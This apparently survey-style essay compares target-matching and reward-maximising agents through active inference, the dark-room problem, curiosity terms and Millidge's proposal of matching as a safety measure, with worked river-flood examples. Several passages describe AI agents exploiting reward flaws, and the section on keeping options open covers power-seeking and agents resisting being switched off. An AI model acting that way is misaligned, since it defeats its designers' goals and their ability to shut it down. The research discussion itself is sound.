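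One candidate is the body, because the brain predicts that internal signals such as glucose level, temperature and heart rate will be at healthy values. Thirst and hunger are departures from those predictions, so staying in the room becomes more surprising over time. This answers Klein's objection about the starving forecaster only if the brain keeps predicting a healthy glucose level while the evidence against it accumulates.

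An ordinary expectation would change with experience, so an animal that was slow to leave the dark room would get used to it. Suppose the day animal updates its model by counting, and starts as if it had already seen 95 light hours and 5 dark ones. Its surprise at the first hour in the dark room is 3.00 nats. After 100 dark hours, its surprise at the next one is 0.64 nats, and after 1,000 it is 0.09.

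Some expectations must therefore resist revision, and Sims argues that many of these must also be innate, because animals could not learn a preference peculiar to their own species from surroundings they share with others. They could still learn facts that hold for every species, such as that two solid objects never occupy the same place. But evidence could revise even an innate expectation in the brain, unless something held it fixed. If the rest of the body does this, for example through metabolism, then a theory of the brain alone leaves out the part of the animal that specifies its niche.

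Sims replies by applying the theory to the whole organism and to its evolution. His example is a cyanobacterium, which photosynthesises by day and fixes nitrogen by night because the two processes are chemically incompatible. An internal clock, which involves no neurons, separates them. The clock's default rhythm can serve as an expectation, and phosphate, which builds up during photosynthesis, can serve as a prediction error that resets the clock. On a longer timescale, each generation counts as an update to the species' expectations, with selection pressure as the error.

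This gives expectations a source outside the animal's own learning, but Sims acknowledges that the charge of triviality grows more serious as the theory widens. The clock's chemistry would work the same way under any description. Clark raises a related difficulty in the 2012 dialogue. Many species share a woodland, each adapted in its own way, and he doubts that free energy could identify the best of them. Friston answers that one could in principle rank them by average surprise. Clark still thinks that accidents of evolutionary and cultural history explain much of what the human mind is like, and that minimising surprise does not account for those accidents.

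### Whether "expectation" is another name for desire

Psychologists usually explain an action by a belief and a desire. A thirsty person wants to quench their thirst, believes that water will do it, and drinks. Many versions of predictive processing, the family of brain theories that includes active inference, replace both the belief and the desire with a prediction. The person predicts that they will drink and then drinks, which makes the prediction true.

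Sun and Firestone point out that a thirsty agent could also remove the error by predicting that it will not drink, which is often easier than finding water. Making the prediction unrevisable would rule this out, but people do revise it when they go without water during a religious fast or because the supply is unsafe. One could add an exception for each case, but people have no innate knowledge of fasting rituals, and a prediction with enough exceptions merely describes what people do. Venter (2016), in *How and why actions are selected*, took a compatible view of an earlier response by Clark. She thought it would avoid the dark room if he added an account of how agents select actions.

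Van de Cruys and colleagues base their answer on precision, the confidence that the brain attaches to a prediction or to an error signal. The brain tends to act on a very precise prediction and to revise an imprecise one in light of evidence. Predictions about bodily needs have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, a social or ideological expectation is temporarily more precise than the expectation of being fed. A child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics and then does badly may lower her expectation, which then works less like a goal and more like an ordinary belief. Van de Cruys and colleagues call the predictions that drive action "optimistic" because the agent expects a good outcome before it has the evidence and then acts to bring it about.

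In their rejoinder, Sun and Firestone imagine a dark room with a balanced electrolyte drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs, which they call the Homeostatic Room. An agent whose expectations cover only its bodily needs should stay there for good, but people probably would not. If the expectations also cover friends and hikes, the agent leaves, but they argue that calling such expectations "optimistic" brings desire back into the theory, because an outcome is good only relative to what somebody wants. For an ascetic, the optimistic prediction is a day of solitary meditation rather than the feast someone else would want.

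Their other argument, which is harder to answer, is that people often predict things they hope to prevent. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may bring less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If people acted to fulfil their predictions, this person would drink more, and the friends, who now share the prediction, would encourage it. Expecting a stock-market crash doesn't motivate people to cause one either. Appealing to low precision doesn't obviously answer the argument, since a person can be very confident of a bad outcome and still try to prevent it.

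More recent work has not closed the gap. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, reviews four published answers:

- Some expectations about bodily states are innate and have priority over the rest.
- The formalism already represents preferred states, and an action becomes more probable as the agent grows more confident that it will lead to them.
- The precision of a belief about an action measures the strength of the desire.
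- Desire is a predicted action in a setting that offers the opportunity for it, with emotion adjusting the precision.

Krupnik's own account makes desire a hierarchy of inferences. "Raw desire" is at the top, and he defines it partly as a preference to go on existing as the particular agent one is. Because this definition includes a preference, the account explains how desire might operate inside the theory but doesn't show that the theory can do without desire. Lundh, who defends active inference against the dark-room objection, has similar reservations. He doubts that a bacterium's preferred states are beliefs, and he holds that prescriptions cannot be reduced to descriptions.

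Sun and Firestone seem to be right about the vocabulary, because an expectation that withstands contrary evidence and moves the agent to act functions as a desire. This weakens the claim that prediction replaces desire, but Friston's reply about the dark room holds, because an animal with such expectations would still leave. The drinker's case also shows why an agent needs to keep its forecast separate from its goal. In the control problems described earlier, the forecast comes from the environment dynamics and the goal from the target distribution.

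Klein also doubts that brains could work by prediction error alone. In an unpublished letter, *Predictive Processing* (2020), he imagines opening his front door and finding an elephant in the living room. If the error signal carries only one bit (right or wrong), the brain needs many guesses to arrive at "elephant". If the signal describes the whole difference between the guess and the elephant, it takes as much bandwidth as describing the elephant. Both options are inefficient, and an animal facing a lion has little time. This is an objection to a theory of brains, and it doesn't affect what an agent with a given target should do.

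### How far curiosity goes, and how long it lasts

Schwartenbeck and colleagues point out that explaining why animals avoid dull places doesn't explain why they seek out new ones. Seth and colleagues answer that an agent that minimises surprise over the long run has to learn about the world first. Leaving the dark room raises prediction error for a while, but what the agent learns outside lowers it later.

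This motive is the information term in Friston's planning objective, which is called expected free energy. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, writes it in a form that amounts to

expected free energy = −(expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

Information gain is the KL divergence from the agent's beliefs after an observation to its beliefs before it, so it is large when an observation would change those beliefs a lot. The agent picks the plan with the lowest total and will accept a less preferred outcome if it learns enough.

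Seth and colleagues say that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics, although three of the four (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley) had criticised the derivation of the standard objective the same year. An agent that only matches a target does not automatically have this term. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) compares the two kinds of agent on a grid where some cells have uncertain effects. The matching agent is expected to plan optimistically through those cells, while the agent with the information term is expected to take a longer, safer path.

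Even with the term included, curiosity may have no effect on behaviour. Corva discusses linear-Gaussian models, a standard case in which states and sensor readings change linearly, with bell-shaped noise of fixed size. In these models, an action changes where the agent expects to be but not how uncertain it is, so every action brings the same amount of information and the term doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. Corva restores the effect by letting the sensor's noise depend on the agent's position. In his example, the agent can stay at position 0, where the noise variance is 1, or move to position 2, where it is 5. Staying brings 0.55 nats of information and moving brings 0.17. Curiosity therefore favours places where the agent can sense well, which in this example is a reason to stay put.

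For a single quantity, Corva's formula becomes

information gain = ½ ln(1 + uncertainty / noise)

with both measured as variances. It shows what happens as the agent learns. Suppose the quantity never changes, and the uncertainty and the noise both start at 1. The first reading is worth 0.35 nats. After ten readings the next one is worth 0.04, and after a hundred it is worth 0.005. If the quantity instead drifts with a variance of 1 per step, uncertainty builds up again between readings, and each new reading stays worth about 0.48 nats however long the agent has been watching.

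*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) separates the value of observing the present state clearly from the value of novelty, which is new information about how the environment works. In an environment with fixed rules, novelty runs out once the agent has learned them. After that, information is valuable only for keeping track of things that change. An agent that cares about nothing beyond the Homeostatic Room might therefore leave, learn how the world works, and come back.

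People seem to act for reasons other than learning. Sun and Firestone give examples that do little to improve future predictions, such as replaying a favourite song, rereading a poem one knows by heart, or finally taking a long-planned trip when terminally ill. They also object that nobody has said whether the long run means a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach perhaps does not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail.

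An agent can vary its behavior without being curious if its preferences already include variety. According to Sims, Schwartenbeck and colleagues observe that agents spread their visits over several states when those states are almost equally valuable. An agent whose target distribution includes music on a third of its evenings will keep playing music that often, even after it knows every song.

Sims uses deeper preferences in a similar way to explain how animals take unexpected opportunities. The neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw had asked whether a woman who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket, since wealth would be an improbable state for her. Sims replies that the woman also has a deeper expectation of being fed and having resources, which the ticket fulfils. This reply works only because the deeper expectation describes what is good for her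 rather than what has usually happened to her.

### Accurate models and the dark room

Baltieri and Buckley (2019) investigated the puzzle with a simulated agent in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*. They traced it mainly to a long-standing belief, inherited from traditional theories of cognition, that agents should encode accurate models of the world. If the brain's task is to describe its surroundings correctly, empty surroundings are the easiest to describe.

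The counting animal supports this diagnosis, since it tolerates the dark room only because its model becomes accurate there. The textbook that Lundh reviews also holds that an organism's model cannot simply mimic the outside world, but must specify the conditions the organism needs to exist. But giving up accuracy doesn't settle what the model should contain instead. If it contains needs and preferences, the questions about where those come from return. Baltieri and Buckley's diagnosis therefore explains why the dark room looked inevitable, but doesn't solve the problem of specifying the niche.

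The problem can also return when engineers derive an agent's preferences from its own model. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an artificial agent that starts without a task and prefers transitions that its world model already predicts with confidence. Under the usual planning rule, these preferences would lead it to a dark room. Changing a scaling parameter in the preferences makes the agent favour actions that should improve its model instead. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a similar danger in defining intelligence as maximising internal reward. Any state of high internal reward can then become a dark room, however little the agent achieves there. A laundry robot, for example, might exploit a flaw in how it is rewarded.

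### Targets that an uneventful life satisfies

These cases show when a matching agent would retreat. Suppose it can make one quiet history certain by shutting itself away. The divergence is then the surprise of that history under the target, which is only 0.01 nats if the target gives it a probability of 0.99. If each hour is independent of the others, 24 hours in the dark room leave a divergence of 72 nats for the day animal and 1.2 nats for the cave animal. The cave animal could remove its 1.2 nats by going out 5% of the time.

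Retreating is therefore the best policy only if the target makes an uneventful life probable, or if everything else the agent can reach is further from the target. Designers might write such a target by accident. A target that lists only bodily needs leads to the Homeostatic Room, and one that the agent keeps revising to fit its own experience can come to favour wherever the agent already is. Some trained agents have hidden in an empty room.

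Retreating to a dark room, like moving uphill from the river, leaves the river unchanged. An agent can meet its target by closing its eyes if the target covers only what the agent sees, but not if it covers the river itself.

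## The view that it settles once the match is good enough

An agent whose target covers the river has to reduce the flood risk, but it may not have to keep reducing it. The KL divergence cannot fall below zero, so once the flood risk matches the target, the agent gains nothing by reducing it further. A maximising agent has no such stopping point, which is the main reason to expect a matching agent to change the world less.

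### Millidge's proposal

Beren Millidge, one of the three researchers who criticised active inference's standard planning objective in 2020, proposed matching as a safety measure in 2022. Most reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest expected reward. People make mistakes when they write reward functions, and learned reward functions contain noise, so an outcome may have the highest reward because of an error. Millidge suggested using the exponential rule to convert the reward into a desired distribution over future states, which the agent would then match.

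If many outcomes are acceptable, the desired distribution spreads over all of them, and the agent keeps each one reasonably likely. Suppose a designer scores 1,000 plans, giving 999 sound ones a reward of 5 each and mistakenly giving a disastrous one a reward of 8. A maximising agent always carries out the disastrous plan. At α = 1, a matching agent does so about 2% of the time, because the sound plans together outweigh it.

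A 2% chance of disaster is still high, and the protection holds only if the designer's mistake is small. If the designer had given the bad plan a reward of 15, the matching agent would choose it 96% of the time.

Millidge also pointed out that typical outcomes need not resemble the most probable one. If the target for 100 tosses of the bendable coin is heads 70% of the time, the most probable single sequence is 100 heads in a row, and a maximising agent produces it every time. Yet about 98% of the sequences drawn from the target contain between 60 and 80 heads, and 100 heads would turn up less than once in a thousand trillion draws. Millidge expected typical outcomes to be safer because errors in a reward do the most damage at its exact optimum.

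His other argument concerns the entropy term, which rewards a spread-out distribution over future states. A universe full of paperclips, the stock example of an AI system pursuing a harmless-sounding goal too far, has very low entropy. Millidge therefore thought that the entropy term would penalise it, along with many other imagined catastrophes.

### Where each kind of agent ends up

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) laid the formal groundwork for the proposal in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*. They used "evidence objective" for maximising and "divergence objective" for matching, and compared the two numerically. The target was the sum of two bell curves, centred on 1 and 4, with variances of 1 and 0.4. The optimiser could adjust the centres and widths of two other bell curves. These collapsed into an extremely sharp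 peak at the target's highest point under the evidence objective, but reproduced the target almost exactly under the divergence objective. The optimiser set its distribution directly, so the comparison shows what each objective favours when nothing in the world constrains the result.

Hafner and colleagues express the difference in the terms of active inference:

KL divergence = expected free energy − entropy of the agent's inputs

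An agent that minimises expected free energy alone is a maximising agent with curiosity added. If it had nothing left to learn, it would settle on the single most probable input. Subtracting the entropy makes the agent sample each input as often as it occurs in the target distribution. So a maximising day animal would choose the room where the light never goes off, while a matching one would stay outdoors, because its divergence is zero there and 0.05 nats in the room.

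Hafner and colleagues say the matching agent occupies a larger niche, but only where the amount of noise varies from place to place, since otherwise the entropy is constant. They also show that a designer can make matching imitate maximising by building the input entropy into the target, which cancels it. A matching agent therefore won't necessarily accept variety.

Millidge and colleagues argue that the entropy term also makes a matching agent curious. The entropy of its observations is the information they carry about hidden causes, plus the noise that would remain if the agent knew those causes. Keeping observations varied therefore gives the agent some reason to learn. But noise raises the entropy as much as information does, so, other things being equal, a matching agent values an hour of radio static as much as an hour of news with the same entropy.

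Matching can reduce reward. If one option wins 90% of the time and another 10%, an agent that always picks the first wins 90% of the time. People in experiments often pick the second about one time in ten, which lowers their winning rate to 82%. Millidge and colleagues suggest that such people may be minimising a divergence, and that the extra exploration could benefit them in a changing world.

Matching a target distribution has improved performance in at least one practical setting. *FlowRL* (2025) trains language models to match a distribution built from the reward. On mathematics benchmarks, it beat two standard reward-maximising methods, GRPO by an average of 10.0% and PPO by 5.1%. The paper attributes this to more varied reasoning, since reward maximisers tend to neglect less common valid approaches. However, a mathematics problem has no surroundings to disturb, so these results don't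 show whether agents trained this way would disturb their surroundings less.

### A flood risk that is low enough

The river example shows how a matching agent becomes satisfied. The agent's target gives a flood a probability of 0.01 each year. The table compares what the two kinds of agent try to minimise, leaving out the penalty for their own actions.

| Yearly flood risk | Matching agent: KL divergence (nats) | Maximising agent: expected negative log target (nats) |
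|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.144 | 0.470 |
| 0.02 | 0.0039 | 0.102 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 0.001 | 0.0067 | 0.015 |
| 0 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |

The matching agent does best at a risk of 0.01 and slightly worse at 0.001, so it has no reason to push the risk below the target. The maximising agent always prefers a lower risk, down to zero.

The matching agent's incentive to reduce the risk also weakens before the risk reaches the target. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.046 nats a year to the maximising agent, wherever the risk starts. It is worth about the same to the matching agent when the risk is 50%, but only 0.004 when the risk falls from 2% to 1%. If building a higher levee to make that last reduction had drawbacks equivalent to 0.01 nats a year, the maximising agent would still build it, but the matching agent would leave the risk at 2%.

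A long time horizon weakens this restraint because the divergence adds up over the years. A single effort that adds 0.1 nats of divergence but lowers the yearly risk from 2% to 1% offsets that increase in 26 years.

A designer might hope to get the same restraint from a better reward. One commenter on the Alignment Forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* makes a similar suggestion about language models, arguing that designers who want varied outputs should reward variety directly instead of keeping the model close to a given distribution.

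A reward for each dry year would not keep the river's flood risk near 1%, because expected reward rises linearly as the risk falls and is therefore highest when the risk is zero. The designer could reward having exactly one flood per century, but a capable maximising agent would then arrange exactly one flood. She could also reward the agent for keeping the risk near 1%, but that amounts to matching a target distribution.

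### Floods that are too rare

At a flood risk of 0.001, a matching agent incurs a penalty of 0.0067 nats, which it will try to remove. This follows from the arithmetic, though Millidge does not discuss it in the proposal. If the river flooded only once in a thousand years, the agent would have a reason to lower the levee until the river flooded once in a hundred.

The agent would not stage floods, provided the target gives a flood a probability of 0.01 whatever the agent does. Breaching the levee makes a flood certain, which leaves a dynamics gap of 4.6 nats. Doing this in 0.9% of years would add a penalty of about 0.041 nats a year, six times the penalty the agent was trying to remove. But if the target covered only floods and not the agent's actions, breaching the levee in 0.9% of years would bring the flood rate up to 1% and match the target perfectly.

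For a single river, the incentive to bring floods back is weak. Abolishing them leaves a mismatch of only 0.0101 nats a year, compared with 1.61 for the river left alone. The target's policy half can also make the agent less likely to act. Suppose the agent has one chance to lower the levee, and the target gives that action a probability of 1%. The agent's best probability of lowering it is 1.4% with 50 years ahead and about 90% with 1,000 years ahead.

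The incentive also grows with the number of things the target covers. Suppose a target copied from health records gives each of a million people a 1% chance of catching some disease in a given year. If doctors eradicate the disease, the yearly divergence is 0.0101 nats per person, or about 10,000 nats for the population if cases are treated as independent, so a matching agent would have a strong reason to bring the disease back.

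The best reply is to specify limits instead of a level. Millidge distinguishes the two in *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), an essay about what an advanced AI system should aim for. A controller that tracks a set course must correct every deviation from it, while one that only keeps a system within limits needs to act only when the system gets near a limit. Millidge wants an AI system to protect the conditions for moral progress in this second way, without steering towards a fixed idea of the good.

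For the river, the designer could accept any flood risk up to 1% and measure the divergence from the nearest acceptable value. A risk of 0.1% would then have no penalty, so the agent would have no reason to damage a levee. The same change would remove the penalty for eradicating a disease. But the designer would have to know which direction is harmless for every quantity in the target. A wetland that depends on occasional floods, for instance, would also need a lower limit on flood risk.

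### What the entropy is measured over

In the paperclip argument, the entropy in the KL divergence measures how uncertain the future is, not how monotonous any particular future would be. If an agent is certain to produce a thriving city, with every detail fixed in advance, the entropy is zero. It is also zero if the agent is certain to produce a universe of paperclips.

A ruined world can also have high entropy, depending on which variables the designer counts. Suppose a town has a reward of 10 and rubble a reward of 0, with α = 1. There are 1,000 ways to arrange the buildings of a town and a billion ways to arrange the same bricks as rubble.

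| What the designer counts as an outcome | Target probability of a town | Target probability of rubble |
|---|---|---|
| "town" or "rubble" | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| every arrangement of the bricks | 2% | 98% |

The reward is the same in both rows. In the second row, each arrangement of rubble is far less probable than each arrangement of the town, but there are a million times as many arrangements of rubble. An agent that perfectly matched this target would usually demolish the town.

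Millidge (2026) partly answers this by noting that entropy always depends on a reference measure, the weights outcomes have before any other information comes in. Ordinary entropy uses equal weights. Millidge also denies that entropy is good in itself, and uses it only to decide how an AI system should revise its uncertainty about moral theories. For that purpose, he suggests using the system's current moral beliefs as the reference. In the town example, a reference that gave "town" and "rubble" equal weight before the reward was applied would restore the first row, however finely the designer described the bricks.

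Choosing a reference removes the ambiguity, but it also weakens the original argument. Once the designer has fixed the target, relabelling the outcomes does not change the KL divergence, and the agent has no separate reason to prefer high entropy. It makes each outcome as likely as it is in the target, so it avoids a universe of paperclips only if the target makes one improbable.

If the number of paperclips is the only variable, a reward of one unit per paperclip puts most of the target's probability at or just below whatever cap the designer sets. A matching agent able to reach the cap would fall short of it by less than one paperclip on average. Matching therefore doesn't fix a reward that keeps growing as the agent takes over more of the world. It helps most when the reward is nearly the same across a wide range of acceptable outcomes, which is the case Millidge had in mind.

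His 2022 proposal also covered only states, so two routes to the same state counted as equally good. The 2026 essay favors judging whole trajectories, because one route might involve suffering and violated consent while another involves agreement. A target over trajectories can make the first route improbable even when both end in the same town.

### Sharp targets

Millidge et al. and Hafner et al. both note that matching becomes maximising as the target gets sharper. In the example with 1,000 plans, lowering α from 1 to 0.25 raises the matching agent's chance of choosing the disastrous plan from 2% to 99.4%. In the river example, if the target risk is one in a million, a 1% risk adds 0.082 nats a year to the divergence, which gives an agent that would otherwise have stopped at 1% a reason to keep building.

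Common training methods can produce sharp targets unintentionally. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns from people's judgements of its answers. Yun, Kim and colleagues argue in *Alignment as Distribution Learning* that the standard RLHF objective favours degenerate, deterministic solutions. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that the KL penalty in such training overweights majority opinions and makes the model's answers less diverse.

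Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the difference between the two answers' rewards is the logarithm of those odds. If the model starts out indifferent between the answers, the target at α = 1 reproduces the 60–40 split. At α = 0.1, the target gives A 98% of the probability. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the KL penalty into its entropy and cross-entropy parts so that designers can control diversity separately.

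The general remedy is to make the target as broad as the designer's uncertainty. Millidge proposed in 2022 that an agent should infer the reward from data and include its remaining uncertainty in the target. In the 2026 essay he adds that ordinary maximising magnifies errors in the reward because it treats the reward as certain. He suggests planning with many possible utility functions, weighted by credibility. This protects against a mistake only if some of those functions don't contain it.

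### Keeping options open

A broad target may still leave an agent inclined to protect itself and gain influence. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that this tendency can arise in any decision procedure that a designer can redirect by swapping the rewards of different outcomes, not only in maximisation. One such procedure is to choose outcomes with probability proportional to the exponential of their utility, which is what a matching agent does when it has full control.

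They illustrate this with a Pac-Man game that has three possible endings. Pac-Man can die at once by running into a ghost, or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. A designer can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in six ways. A maximising agent stays alive in four of them, because two of the three endings require survival.

For a matching agent at α = 5, the same calculation gives a 33% chance of survival when death has a utility of 10, 76% when it has a utility of 5, and 91% when it has a utility of 0. The average across all six assignments is two in three, the same as for the maximising agent, although whether Pac-Man survives is less certain under any one assignment.

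Turner and Tadepalli's result describes tendencies across many possible goals, so it doesn't predict what an agent with a carefully chosen goal will do. Matching gives the designer finer control over this than maximising does. If the target has the agent switched off in 30% of histories, a matching agent with full control will let itself be switched off 30% of the time. A maximising agent with the same target would stay on in every history if it was on in the most probable one.

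## What the target says about how the environment behaves

The dynamics in a matching agent's target strongly affect what the agent does to its surroundings. A designer can take these dynamics from histories that some real policy would produce in the same environment, or multiply the real dynamics by a factor for reward. She can also use the dynamics of a different world, or leave the dynamics out and specify only what the agent should observe.

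The table applies all four methods to one year on the river, which floods with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone and 0.1 if the agent lays sandbags. Targets that cover actions start with the agent laying sandbags in half of all years. The reward for a flood is −4.6, chosen so that the reward alone makes a flood 1% likely (the exponential of −4.6 is about 1/99). The last column gives the flood risk the agent would choose if it could set the risk freely, with no penalty for its own actions.

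| How the designer builds the target | Years with sandbags | Flood risk | Risk if freely set |
|---|---|---|---|
| histories of operators who lay sandbags half the time | 50% | 30% | whatever the operators chose |
| real dynamics weighted by reward | 86% | 15% | 0 |
| floods in 1% of years, with nothing else specified | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| dynamics of a calmer river, which floods in 1% of years whatever the agent does | 81% | 17% | 1% |

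### Histories that a real policy would produce

Suppose the designer records the river's operators at work and uses the distribution of the recorded histories as the target. The same river produced those histories, so the target's dynamics equal the real ones, and every dynamics gap in the chain rule is zero. The agent can close the remaining policy gaps and match the target exactly by acting as the operators did, provided it can observe whatever they based their decisions on.

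The agent then changes the river exactly as much as the operators would. For example, it builds a dam only if they would have built one. This is the clearest case of an agent that settles, because the divergence reaches zero and stays there, but how much the agent interferes still depends on the people it imitates.

Imitation learning uses targets like this. *SR-Reward* (2025) explains that each policy corresponds to one distribution over states and actions, so an agent can recover an expert's policy by matching the expert's distribution. Agents that copy only the expert's actions tend to drift, because a small error leads to an unfamiliar state where the next prediction is less accurate, and the errors accumulate. Matching the states as well keeps the agent near situations that appear in the demonstrations. It also gives the agent a limited reason to change its surroundings, since an error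 or a storm may create conditions that never appear in the operators' records.

*Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches only states, so it needs no record of an expert's actions. Diffusion models generate data by removing noise in steps, and the target here consists of real data with various amounts of noise added. The policy learns to pass through similar intermediate states, and its environment consists only of the partly denoised samples.

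Editing the records can make an exact match impossible. Suppose the designer deletes every year with a flood. Some of the remaining years were dry because of sandbags and others by luck, but in the edited target the river never floods. The real river floods one year in ten even with sandbags, so the divergence is infinite for every policy. Weighting by reward is a gentler edit that makes bad years rarer without deleting them.

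### The real dynamics, weighted by reward

Levine's conversion multiplies the real dynamics by the exponential of total reward. The actual distribution contains the same dynamics, so they cancel when one logarithm is subtracted from the other:

ln actual − ln target = sum over time steps of (ln policy − reward) + constant

Averaging over what actually happens gives

KL(actual ‖ target) = −(expected total reward + entropy of the agent's actions) + constant

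Minimising this is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The agent earns as much reward as it can while keeping its choice of actions varied.

Hafner and colleagues remark that putting the environment's dynamics in the target "gives up direct control over the agent's input preferences", where inputs are what the agent observes. For example, if a river that nobody can influence floods in half of all years, the reward of −4.6 for a flood produces a target with floods in 1% of years. If the river instead floods in 99 years out of 100, the same reward produces a target with floods in 50% of years. How often the target contains a flood therefore depends on the river's behavior as well as the reward the designer chose.

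This target also removes the point at which a matching agent would settle. The agent keeps pushing the flood risk towards zero, as a maximising agent would, limited only by the entropy of its actions. Any tendency to settle has to come from the reward, so the agent retreats to a dark room if the reward favours quiet and remakes its surroundings if doing so earns enough reward.

### Good luck that no policy can command

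The unmanaged river floods in about 1% of years in the weighted target, but in half of years in reality. The difference is good luck that no policy can bring about. Levine shows what happens if the agent counts on this luck when it plans.

The target has sandbags in 64% of years, because many of its dry years were dry by luck, without sandbags. An agent that copied this figure would face a 24% flood risk. An agent that minimises the divergence given the river's real behaviour lays sandbags in 86% of years, which lowers the risk to 15%.

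The two agents calculate the value of an action differently:

- Copying the target: value = reward + ln(average of exp(value of the next state))
- Accepting the real dynamics: value = reward + average value of the next state

Very good outcomes dominate the first average even when they are improbable. Suppose an agent that starts out indifferent chooses between a certain reward of 2 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.01 and −5 otherwise. In the target distribution, the agent takes the gamble 97% of the time and almost always wins. An agent that copied those choices in the real environment would lose 99% of its gambles. The agent that accepts the real dynamics gambles only about once in a thousand choices.

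According to Levine, the copying agent assumes it can choose the world's responses as well as its own actions, subject to a penalty for departing from the real probabilities. It acts as though the river were already under control. He corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed during the calculation, so that only the policy can vary. Sandbags and levees are still available, but the agent has to use them to get their benefits.

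If the dynamics are deterministic, the target doesn't depend on lucky outcomes, and an exact match exists. Language models come close to this case because their histories are mostly their own text. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) shows that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching. In *Laguerre-MPPI* (2026), the distribution covers only the controller's sequences of control signals. The controller sets all of these itself, so it can match the target exactly, which is the only way to minimize its objective.

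Agents rarely know the dynamics of their environment. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), which criticises Levine's framing, defines reinforcement learning as learning to control an unknown system. In *MAXINFORL*, Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024) keep the real dynamics in the target, but the distribution they compare with it uses the agent's predictions, averaged over the dynamics it considers possible. The dynamics then no longer cancel, which leaves a bonus equal to the information the agent expects to gain about them.

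Their agents outperformed every baseline on standard control tasks. But the bonus arises because the average is over futures the agent predicts. If the average were over what actually happens, the dynamics would cancel whether or not the agent knew them. The bonus fades as the agent learns, like the value of novelty.

### Inputs without the dynamics

If the target leaves out the environment's dynamics, the designer regains control over the inputs. The divergence then splits into the same two terms as for the coin, and the agent tries to make the inputs themselves follow the target. Suppose the target has floods in 1% of years. The agent lays sandbags every year, because they lower the risk only to 10%. With a better levee, it would lower the risk to 1% and stop. This target therefore supports the prediction that the agent reshapes its surroundings and then settles. But if the inputs come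 from a camera, the agent might do equally well by pointing the camera somewhere drier, which is closer to the dark room.

State marginal matching, the method of Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, is a related approach. Its target covers only the share of time that the agent should spend in each state. Minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising an artificial reward for each state:

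reward = ln(target share) − ln(actual share)

Suppose the target is for a robot to spend a quarter of its time in each of four rooms. If it spends 40% of its time in the kitchen and 10% in the hall, the kitchen's reward is −0.47 and the hall's is +0.92, so the robot has a reason to move. When the share of time it spends in each room matches the target, every reward is zero.

These rewards change whenever the policy does, which makes training harder. An agent that always responded to its latest policy could cycle through the same policies without settling on one. Lee and colleagues therefore train each new policy against the average of how often all earlier policies visited each state. The finished agent picks one of the saved policies at random for each episode. In simulated and real-world tasks, the method explored faster and adapted to new tasks more quickly than earlier methods.

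Lee and colleagues also point out that curiosity based on prediction errors disappears once an agent can predict everything. Their objective keeps rewarding variety, because the agent must keep spending the target share of its time in each state. An agent whose target gives every state equal probability would therefore not settle in a dark room. But if "flood" and "dry" were the only two states, the same target would require the river to flood every other year. Lee and colleagues suggest giving dangerous states low probabilities, which brings back the problem of specifying the world in detail. The target also leaves out the agent's actions, so it does not discourage the agent from causing floods itself.

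Recent work applies distribution targets to narrower sets of outcomes. In *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward only marks states as goals or non-goals, and the agent should spread its visits evenly over the goals. An agent that only maximised reward could visit one goal forever. The paper measures diversity as minus half the sum of the squared visit probabilities. For an agent that spends all its time at goals, this is −0.5 if it visits one goal and −0.125 if it visits four equally often. In *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026), the target is a distribution over the total return at the end of an episode. If no policy can match the target exactly, the method looks for the closest distribution that a policy can reach.

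Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* that, under certain conditions, the best policy brings the distribution of states to the target and keeps it there. One condition is that the target distribution stays the same from one step to the next under that policy, so an agent can't hold a distribution that no action would sustain.

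One test of a practical version used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The benchmark reward favours speed, but the target covers only speeds in a band just below a limit, with the torso held level. The main comparison was with soft actor-critic, a standard maximum-entropy method. With no sensor noise, the soft actor-critic agent broke the limit on about 219 steps per episode and was close to the target on only 1% of late steps. Adding a constraint on speeding reduced the violations to about 7 steps and raised the share near the target to 23%. Of all the methods, an agent given both the target and the constraint came closest to the target and broke the limit least often.

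The target was less reliable without the constraint, and only two of the five training runs stayed in the band. All these agents also received the benchmark's reward for speed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of matching. It does show that an agent can settle without becoming idle, because the runner has to keep running to stay in the band.

### Dynamics from a different world

The river target used in earlier sections, with a flood risk of 1% whatever the agent does, has dynamics borrowed from a calmer river. Eysenbach and colleagues combine borrowed dynamics with a reward. Their agent, which learned to walk around a missing wall, practises in one world for a target with the dynamics of a second. The dynamics therefore don't cancel, and they leave the correction described earlier (log probability in the second world minus log probability in the practice world):

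KL(actual ‖ target) = −expected sum of (reward + correction + action entropy) + constant

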